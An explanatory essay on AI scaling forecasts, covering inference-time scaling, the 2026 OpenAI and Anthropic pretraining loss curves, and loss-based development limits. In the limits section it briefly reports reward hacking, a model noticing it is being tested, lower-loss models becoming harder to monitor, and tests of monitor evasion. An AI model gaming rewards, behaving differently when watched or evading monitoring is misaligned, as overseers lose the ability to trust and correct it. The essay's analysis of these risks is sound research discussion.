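Researchers use the term "inference-time scaling" for several methods. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that a model can extend a single chain of reasoning, produce many complete answers and choose among them, or search through partial solutions. These methods fail in different ways, so a chart of accuracy against "inference compute" means little unless it specifies the method.

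If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 2% success rate, 64 attempts include a correct one about 73% of the time, but the user benefits only if there is a way to identify it. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt, 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring model ranked 1,000 answers. A version of o1 trained further for programming scored 213 points at an international olympiad by choosing 50 submissions per problem from many candidates. It would have scored 156 by choosing at random. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

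Gains from RL and from repeated attempts don't simply add up. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models with RL on mathematics problems. Success with one attempt usually rose, but the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts often fell below the base model's, especially in mathematics. RL had made the models use some approaches more often and others, which occasionally worked, less often. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the Qwen model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

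Longer reasoning, unlike training, adds compute to every query, which changes the earlier calculation of the best model size. If a service expected to process 5 trillion tokens but samples each answer three or four times, it will process about 17 trillion, and the best size in the earlier table falls from 40 billion parameters to 30 billion. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimizes pretraining and repeated sampling together and also favours small models trained for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that a small model with well-allocated reasoning can beat a larger one on hard problems, but cautions that this depends on the task and the method of search or checking. Developers can also train models to reason with fewer tokens. Meta penalized Muse Spark for long reasoning during RL, and the model at first thought for longer, then learned to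 solve problems with far fewer tokens.

### How narrow the evidence is

Many groups have supported pretraining forecasts with series of models trained at increasing scale, with hundreds of models and extrapolations of several hundredfold or more in compute. The best public forecasts of RL for language models extend a run to two or three times the compute used in the fit, mostly in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) covers the widest range of model sizes, with 54 runs on models of 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, also in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues tested S-curve and straight-line fits on later parts of their runs and found that the forecasts' reliability varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

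Longer extrapolations have succeeded in games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play two games and predicted results at up to 100 times the compute. The average game score was too irregular to extrapolate, because the size of a reward need not reflect how much the player has learned. So they compared players on identical copies of each game, counted the higher score as a win, and calculated ratings like those used in chess. These ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. But in one game, the best model size shrank over part of the compute range before growing again, and Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting scaling laws for every RL task.

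## Reading the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Large developers seldom publish the losses of the models they sell. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released a chart of the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later. Both companies were taking part in a debate about slowing AI development, in which OpenAI had proposed limits based partly on loss.

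### OpenAI's curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large dataset. In Pachocki's view, most other methods harness the intelligence that pretraining produces, so progress in pretraining is central to understanding progress in AI.

OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of 13 base models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The first two losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the others from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' curves. The last column is *e* raised to minus the loss, the probability that the model typically gave to the actual next token.

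| Model | Date | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

All these losses are far below the floor of 1.8 nats that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for Chinchilla's training text. This is consistent with their estimate because code is more predictable than ordinary writing and the two companies' tokenizers differ.

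Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) guesses from the chart's labels that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an unreleased model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At that loss, a model would typically give the actual next token a probability of one half. Pachocki also thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

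The forecast doesn't specify which abilities will appear. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would arrive at which point on this scale. Likewise, Du and colleagues could identify their loss thresholds only after some model had crossed them.

### A bend in early 2026

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, leaving out the unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

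At the old rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years. At the new rate, it would take less than five months. The forecast is sensitive to how the lines are drawn, and the steep line covers less than a year. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on the fit. At four times the old rate, the change would take about eight months, and at ten times, just over three.

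The old rate averages two very different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08 in a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely moved for almost three years, apart from GPT-4.5. thezvi points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was little better than GPT-4 on this measure. The fall in 2026 is therefore seven times as fast as the old rate but only about twice as fast as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

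### What could have caused the faster fall

A backlog of delayed improvements would produce this shape. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and cites Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used its spare compute for a few progressively larger runs. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for this, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. gw considers this the default explanation, though not a certain one, and criticizes METR for leaving it out. If it is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The unreleased model's loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, so the loss was still falling in November.

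The backlog explanation is about the timing of the improvement, not how much of it came from compute and how much from better methods. OpenAI hasn't published the compute used for each model, so outsiders can't separate the two. There is slightly more evidence about Anthropic. METR studied a similar speed-up there in an index of benchmark scores and concluded that faster growth in training compute was not the cause (quoted in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay 2026). Anthropic also says that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Better methods are therefore the more likely explanation at Anthropic, but OpenAI may be different.

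AI systems may also have sped up the research, though probably too late to have caused the initial bend. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. If OpenAI was in a similar position, AI-led research was too rare in February to have started the fall, and dprkay guesses that better methods take a further three to six months to show up in pretraining. AI-led research could have helped sustain the fall later in the year. These figures leave out smaller contributions, such as writing code for a project that a person leads.

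More direct evidence exists but isn't public. Anthropic gave METR confidential data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. When dprkay redrew METR's public chart of the index, a single jump in the spring followed by a moderately steeper trend fitted about as well as METR's own line.

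### Whether the bend is real

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. thezvi doubts this but mentions two possible problems. One is that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. A tokenizer that splits the same code into fewer tokens leaves more to predict in each one. If the new one used 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change could have hidden progress in 2024 and made the early part of the curve too flat. It could not have caused the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

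The other problem is that the test set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges. But every model predicts the same code, so an unusual sample would shift all the losses in roughly the same direction. It would be more serious if code resembling the test set had entered the later models' training data, which outsiders cannot check.

Ord has also objected that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on other text. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the losses of open models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all published after the models' training data ended, and found that the three sets of losses were strongly correlated. That makes it less likely that code is a special case, but OpenAI's mix of training data could have changed more than that of the open models. OpenAI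 could settle the question by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

### Dates in place of compute

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date instead of model size, data or compute, so it isn't a scaling law. The passage of time doesn't itself lower loss, so the trend can bend whenever a company changes its budget, its methods or the size of model it releases. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP. That would help separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, although the models would still differ in their recipes.

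A hypothetical example shows how much the missing information matters. It assumes that OpenAI's methods did not change and that its reducible loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.18, as Besiroglu and colleagues' constants imply for compute-optimal models. The table gives the extra compute needed under three assumptions about the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Compute to go from 0.90 to 0.76 | Compute to go from 0.76 to 0.70 |
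|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6× | 1.6× |
| 0.5 | 11× | 4.4× |
| 0.6 | 34× | 14× |

If the loss has no floor, a modest increase in compute would explain the whole fall, and the next step would be easy. If the floor is 0.6, OpenAI would have needed 34 times the compute, or an equivalent improvement in methods, and would need another factor of 14 to reach 0.70. OpenAI knows how much compute it used and can fit its own floor, so its internal forecasts may be much better than ones that extend the trend over time, but nobody outside the company can test them.

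### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied for the company. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The table shows some of the losses Anthropic published, as 机器之心 reports them, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

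| Model | Date | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
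| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own data and units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the curves. Claude's losses are much lower, but this doesn't mean that it predicts text better than OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's curve also steepens in 2026, though less sharply. The loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and fell by about 0.018 a year until February 2025. It fell by about 0.043 a year between Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, at 0.250, and the unreleased model in November. This comparison probably exaggerates the change, because a released model's date on the chart is usually some time after its pretraining ended, which is not the case for an unreleased model. The models also differ in size,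 since Sonnet is not Anthropic's largest line.

METR reached a similar conclusion. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup was less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This gives some support to the backlog explanation, since Anthropic had no long pause and its curve changed slope less.

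### Models with similar losses and different abilities

Kaplan's main objection to relying on loss is that it leaves out the effects of later reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's models show can be large. The third column below gives Anthropic's index, and the fourth gives public ECI scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
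|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss changed by only 0.002 while the index rose by about 20 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored about ten points lower. The two indices agree closely, so this pattern isn't specific to Anthropic's measurements. The models also differed in their later training, so loss may still help predict ability. If two models had the same later training, the one with the lower loss would probably be stronger.

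Loss and ability also began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose nearly twice as fast from April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute around then. But when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's capability index showed a matching acceleration.

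On December 5, three METR researchers proposed an explanation for the mismatch, according to Techkoll. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many output tokens. Benchmarks that allow long answers reward both abilities. OpenAI's models could have improved mainly at using output tokens in 2024 and 2025 and mainly at prediction in 2026, which would explain why the index rose steadily throughout. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower perplexity.

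METR published this as a preliminary note, with less review than its usual reports. It implies that gains from longer reasoning slowed in 2026, since otherwise the index should have risen faster when the base models improved. Researchers could test the idea by limiting every model to the same short answers. If it is right, scores would rise little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and much faster afterwards. In an existing result that points the same way, Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. However, Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on tasks like these.

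### Loss as a basis for limits

Kaplan's summary of the proposal says Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. According to 机器之心, Pachocki chose loss because it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't reach a maximum score as benchmarks do, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested. He also chose it because a company can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that may introduce new risks.

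A limit on loss alone would have allowed some stronger models and blocked weaker ones. A limit of 0.89, for instance, would have let OpenAI release o3 but not GPT-4.5. Developers could also keep improving their models after reaching the limit. To estimate how quickly they might do so, Ivanov used 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to fit a linear equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same were true of closed models, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

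OpenAI's models suggest that this rate can vary a lot. Their scores from Epoch AI rose by about 18 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, as the company switched to reasoning models. In the next eight months, up to GPT-5.2, they rose by about 5 points. That is a rate of about 8 points a year, which is close to Ivanov's figure. Loss hardly changed in either period. A cap might therefore slow progress substantially in ordinary times but do little to stop another change as large as the switch to reasoning models. Ivanov also warns that progress could follow a different pattern under a cap, when methods outside pretraining would be the only way to improve.

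A company could also raise its measured loss without making its final product worse. Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other training objectives, and testing on text whose format differs from the training data. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns some real text zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by making such changes. To lower its score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, which auditors could detect more easily.

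A common limit would also need a common scale, such as loss per byte on a shared text. thezvi thinks the figures are useful even without this, because each company's progress relative to its own earlier models matters most at first.

Kaplan's last objection is that a cap would push companies towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways. Anthropic also compared four models that went through later training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. A comparison of four models is weak evidence, though, and Kaplan admits that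 Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

OpenAI worries about the opposite risk, because it found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve too. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown which risk is greater.

Anthropic proposes to keep loss as an early warning and also track capability scores after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and the share of AI research that AI systems do. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check unreleased models. This would cover the gains from reinforcement learning that a cap on loss misses, but most of the added measurements come after the company has trained the model.

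## What scaling forecasts got right and wrong

A forecast made before the result is known is a much better test than a curve fitted to finished training runs, because anyone fitting a curve afterwards can try several equations and keep whichever works. Few developers have published such forecasts. OpenAI reported the best-known example after the result was known, and the open Marin project has since publicly registered several.

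### Losses forecast before the result

Shortly after OpenAI began training GPT-4, it forecast the model's final loss on a collection of its own code. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. The fit used only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and no partial results from GPT-4. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the fitted curve.

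Extrapolating that far is difficult. In the earlier example with three assumed floors, curves through the same two small runs gave losses from 1.74 to 2.08 after another 10,000-fold increase in compute. OpenAI had the advantage of small runs that spanned a very wide range of compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) puts the full range on OpenAI's chart at about ten orders of magnitude, so the small runs covered about six and the forecast covered the other four.

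OpenAI published this forecast in March 2023 together with the result and gave no figure for the error. Companies have little reason to publish forecasts that failed, so one success doesn't show how often the method works. OpenAI planned to register forecasts of models' abilities before future large training runs and hoped other developers would do the same.

Marin has come closest to doing this for loss. It fitted a scaling law to Delphi models trained with up to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and registered a forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. That run took 10^23 FLOP, about 300 times as much as the largest run in the fit. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss. Using Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a 0.2% error in loss corresponds to misjudging the compute by about 11%.

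Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good curves for this ladder can differ by a factor of at least 14 in compute over that distance. Marin's chosen curve was one of the accurate ones, but one run isn't enough to tell how much of that was luck. The run was also small by commercial standards, since Llama 3 405B used 380 times as much compute.

*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a second test, on a mixture-of-experts model that uses 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters on each token. Marin registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before launching the run in spring 2026. According to a summary on the site that reposted the announcement, the finished model had a lower loss, which would mean the forecast was too pessimistic.

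A third Marin run, with 535 billion total parameters and 23 billion active, has been harder to forecast. Marin extrapolated its law from four smaller runs. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) compared that law with their own forecast, which they froze on August 25, when the run was 3.84% complete. They made their forecast with TabPFN, a general-purpose model for predicting values in tables, using the same four runs and the first five measurements from the large one. Over the next 14 measurements, Marin's law was off by 0.058 on average and TabPFN by 0.022.

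TabPFN was more accurate than Marin only when it used the early measurements. Without them, its average error was 0.079, worse than Marin's. This supports the earlier advice to train the target model for part of its run and then extrapolate, although a laboratory that does so has already committed the compute. Li and Liu also settled their scoring rules only after the first two new measurements had arrived. When they checked the public log on September 24, the run was marked as crashed at 14.6% of its planned length, so neither forecast had yet been compared with a final loss.

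Some problems in large runs don't show up in small ones. When Marin scaled an existing recipe up to 32 billion parameters, the loss followed the expected path for about 70,000 steps, but with many more spikes than at smaller sizes. A fitted curve describes the loss of a healthy run and can't be used to predict whether a particular run will become unstable.

The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies it to particle physics, using runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP to predict the results of five models that the researchers trained afterwards. The largest of these models used 113 times as much compute as the largest run used in the fit. The largest prediction error was 0.66%.

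Fits made after the fact are useful mainly for comparing equations. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits the five smallest Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and extrapolates to the 12-billion-parameter model. A power law with no floor predicts a loss 0.50 nats too low. Adding a floor cuts the average error on the larger models from about 22% to 6% on one version of the training data and to 10% on another. The 12-billion-parameter model is less than nine times the size of the largest model in the fit, yet the poor choice of equation led to a far larger error than Marin's forecast made with a 300-fold extrapolation.

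### The advice to train bigger models

Kaplan and colleagues' loss curves turned out better than their advice to developers, which was to put most of any new compute into a larger model. Developers then trained the models in this table on fewer than two tokens per parameter. The last column uses Besiroglu and colleagues' constants to estimate each model's training compute relative to what the best split between model size and data would need to reach the same loss.

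| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute used, relative to the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.6× |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 2.0× |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 2.9× |

The waste grew because models got larger while the amount of training text stayed about the same. Kaplan and colleagues' rule would have made it worse, because it recommends an even larger model, with about 640 billion parameters, for the compute that went into Megatron-Turing NLG.

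Laboratories trained large models on too little text, and nobody published a correction for two years, partly because the loss forecasts looked good. GPT-3's developers reported in 2020 that its loss stayed close to the earlier power-law trend. But a curve fitted to large models trained on too little text can predict the loss of the next such model quite well. The mistake shows only when someone uses the same compute to train a smaller model on more text, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla.

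### Where the first trends had to break

Kaplan and colleagues also expected their own trends to break down before around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, where their compute and data equations would contradict each other. With the constants that *Logarithmic-time Schedules* quotes from their paper, the predicted loss at that point is about 1.7.

They warned that the crossing point was highly sensitive to the exponents, because the two curves have similar slopes. Their direct fit gave a compute exponent of 0.050, but another of their equations implied 0.054. That difference could make the curves cross at a compute budget several times smaller.

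The warning was sound, but language models have improved past the limit the equations implied. Llama 3 405B used about 40 times as much compute as the crossing point, and larger models have kept improving since. The equations contradicted each other because Kaplan and colleagues advised increasing data so slowly, roughly as C^0.27, and in hindsight the contradiction was evidence that this advice was wrong. Their data equation has an exponent of 0.095, so if data grows as C^0.5 instead, the lowest loss the data allows falls roughly as C^0.048. That is almost as fast as the loss they predicted from compute, so the crossing point moves to far more compute.

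### Forecasts that text would run out

In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would probably exhaust the supply of high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated that public text written by people amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would run out of it between 2026 and 2032.

The first date forecast for running out of high-quality text has passed, and pretraining has not stopped. Llama 3 and Kimi K2 each used only about 15 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than in the preceding years. The original forecast defined high-quality text narrowly, as sources such as books and scientific papers. Developers then found that carefully filtered web pages, which are far more plentiful, also gave good results, and that repeating the same text a few times is almost as useful as adding new text.

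It is too early to tell whether the revised forecast is right, because its range of dates has only just begun. The forecast may also be hard to judge, since the largest companies don't disclose how much text they use or how much of it other models generated.

### The plateau claims of 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, the model OpenAI was preparing as GPT-4's successor, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI staff thought Orion was not reliably better than GPT-4 at certain tasks, including coding. That month Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At the NeurIPS conference in December, he predicted that the current form of pretraining would end, because computing power was growing but the internet's supply of text was not.

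OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was a better base model than its predecessors, with the lowest pretraining loss of any model OpenAI had released by then. But reinforcement learning had already produced larger gains, and GPT-4.5 did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at mathematics and programming. Many users found it expensive for what it added. OpenAI withdrew it from its API that July.

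It is harder to tell whether GPT-4.5 matched its scaling forecast, because OpenAI has published neither the forecast nor the compute. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote at its release that it used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. With the exponent of 0.18 from the previous section, that increase should cut the reducible loss by about a third. The irreducible loss on OpenAI's code can't be above 0.732, since an unreleased model has reached that loss. GPT-4's loss was 0.91, so the forecast for GPT-4.5 would be 0.85 or lower, compared with an actual loss of 0.876.

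GPT-4.5 fell short by this rough standard, but an uncorrected change of tokenizer could reverse that conclusion. If GPT-4's comparable loss was really about 0.96, as in the earlier example, the forecast for GPT-4.5 would be 0.88 or lower, and the model may have met it.

Sutskever's remark to Reuters described the losses of that period fairly well. OpenAI's losses were nearly flat, except for GPT-4.5's, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses.

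Scaling laws relate loss to compute, and few models released in 2023 and 2024 seem to have used much more pretraining compute than GPT-4. A scaling law would have predicted little improvement in their losses, so a period of little improvement in a company's releases doesn't mean that the scaling curve has flattened.

The inference that AI progress as a whole was slowing was wrong even then. Capability scores rose faster from April 2024, as described earlier, and Epoch AI finds a 40% acceleration from October 2024 in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks models can complete by how long those tasks take a person. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls it ironic that the faster trend began when people were saying pretraining was hitting a wall.

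The forecast that pretraining would plateau failed in 2026. Cotra and Denain found that loss began to fall much faster at OpenAI that year, and it began to fall somewhat faster at Anthropic. Raschka, who had argued throughout 2025 that pretraining was boring rather than plateauing, took OpenAI's chart as confirmation. Raschka expects large laboratories to keep investing in pretraining, with some gains coming from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training text.

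Sutskever's prediction in December that pretraining "as we know it" would end was vaguer, so it is harder to score. Pretraining has not ended, but "as we know it" could cover the changes that did happen, including more synthetic text and a larger role for reinforcement learning.

### Compute as a measure of ability

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, leading models would use 3 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP by the autumn of 2026, up from Epoch's estimate of about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Policymakers assumed that the most capable models would also take the most compute to train. In October 2023, a US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. Under the European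 Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

In late 2026, some people still placed the leading models near the trend. On November 30, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put them at roughly 10^27 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks objected to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOP because it could burden smaller developers and help richer ones.

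Four days later, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A commenter replied that "most" allows exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

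Even so, most of the year's Claude models used less than a thirtieth of the compute that the trend implied. In a note that Willison (2025) reposted in March 2025, Anthropic said that it had trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet with less than 10^26 FLOP, for a few tens of millions of dollars, and that later models would be much bigger. That forecast may still have been right, since a model can be much bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and remain below 10^26 FLOP.

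Forecasts of rising total spending were much more accurate than forecasts of the size of single training runs. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Even a training run that cost ten times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's would be only a few percent of that quarter's spending. Developers also need compute to serve users and run experiments, and neither counts towards the training compute of a released model.

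A scaling law relates compute to loss for one training recipe, so it does not imply that a fixed amount of compute will produce the same ability every year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later. At Ho and colleagues' estimate of a factor of six, it would take about 5 × 10^23. Both figures are below the European threshold.

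McCandlish similarly concluded that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that escaped regulation for this reason. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. It expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors' because it believes it trains more efficiently. McCandlish also wants rules to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

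A lower compute threshold would only postpone the problem if methods keep improving at anything like the same rate. One concern is that this also undermines proposals for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since a developer might soon be able to build a dangerous model on a cluster too small to be monitored. But compute remains useful as a rough filter. Regulators can estimate it before a model exists, unlike test scores, and more compute still produces a stronger model when the methods are the same.

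### The forecasts compared

The table groups the forecasts by type and includes OpenAI's forecast for the programming benchmark HumanEval.

| Type | Forecast | Range of extrapolation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, registered before the run | Marin's 25-billion-parameter model | 300 times the compute | Within 0.2% |
| Loss, registered before the run | Marin's 129-billion-parameter model | From smaller runs to 10^23 FLOP | Reportedly below the forecast of 2.252 |
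| Loss, made before the runs | Five particle-physics models | Up to 113 times the compute | Within 0.66% |
| Loss, made early in the run and published afterwards | GPT-4 | At least 10,000 times the compute | Very close, but with no published error |
| Loss, recorded early in the run | Marin's 535-billion-parameter model | From four smaller runs | Off by 0.058 on average up to 14.6% of the run; final loss untested by late September 2026 |
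| Loss, fitted afterwards | 12-billion-parameter Pythia, with no floor | 9 times the model size | 0.50 nats too low |
| Benchmark, registered before the run ended | GPT-4 on HumanEval | At least 1,000 times the compute | Accurate, except on the easiest problems |
| Split of compute | Best model size grows as C^0.73 (2020) | Over 100 times the model size | Models used 1.6 to 2.9 times the compute they needed |
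| Limit | The 2020 equations fail by about 9 × 10^23 FLOP | Many orders of magnitude in compute | Right about the equations, but models kept improving |
| Limit | High-quality text runs out before 2026 (2022) | Up to 4 years | Wrong |
| Limit | Pretraining has plateaued (2024) | No end date | Fitted OpenAI's losses until early 2026, then failed |
| Size of runs | Compute grows four- to fivefold a year from GPT-4 | 3.5 years | Most 2026 Claude models used less than a thirtieth of the trend |
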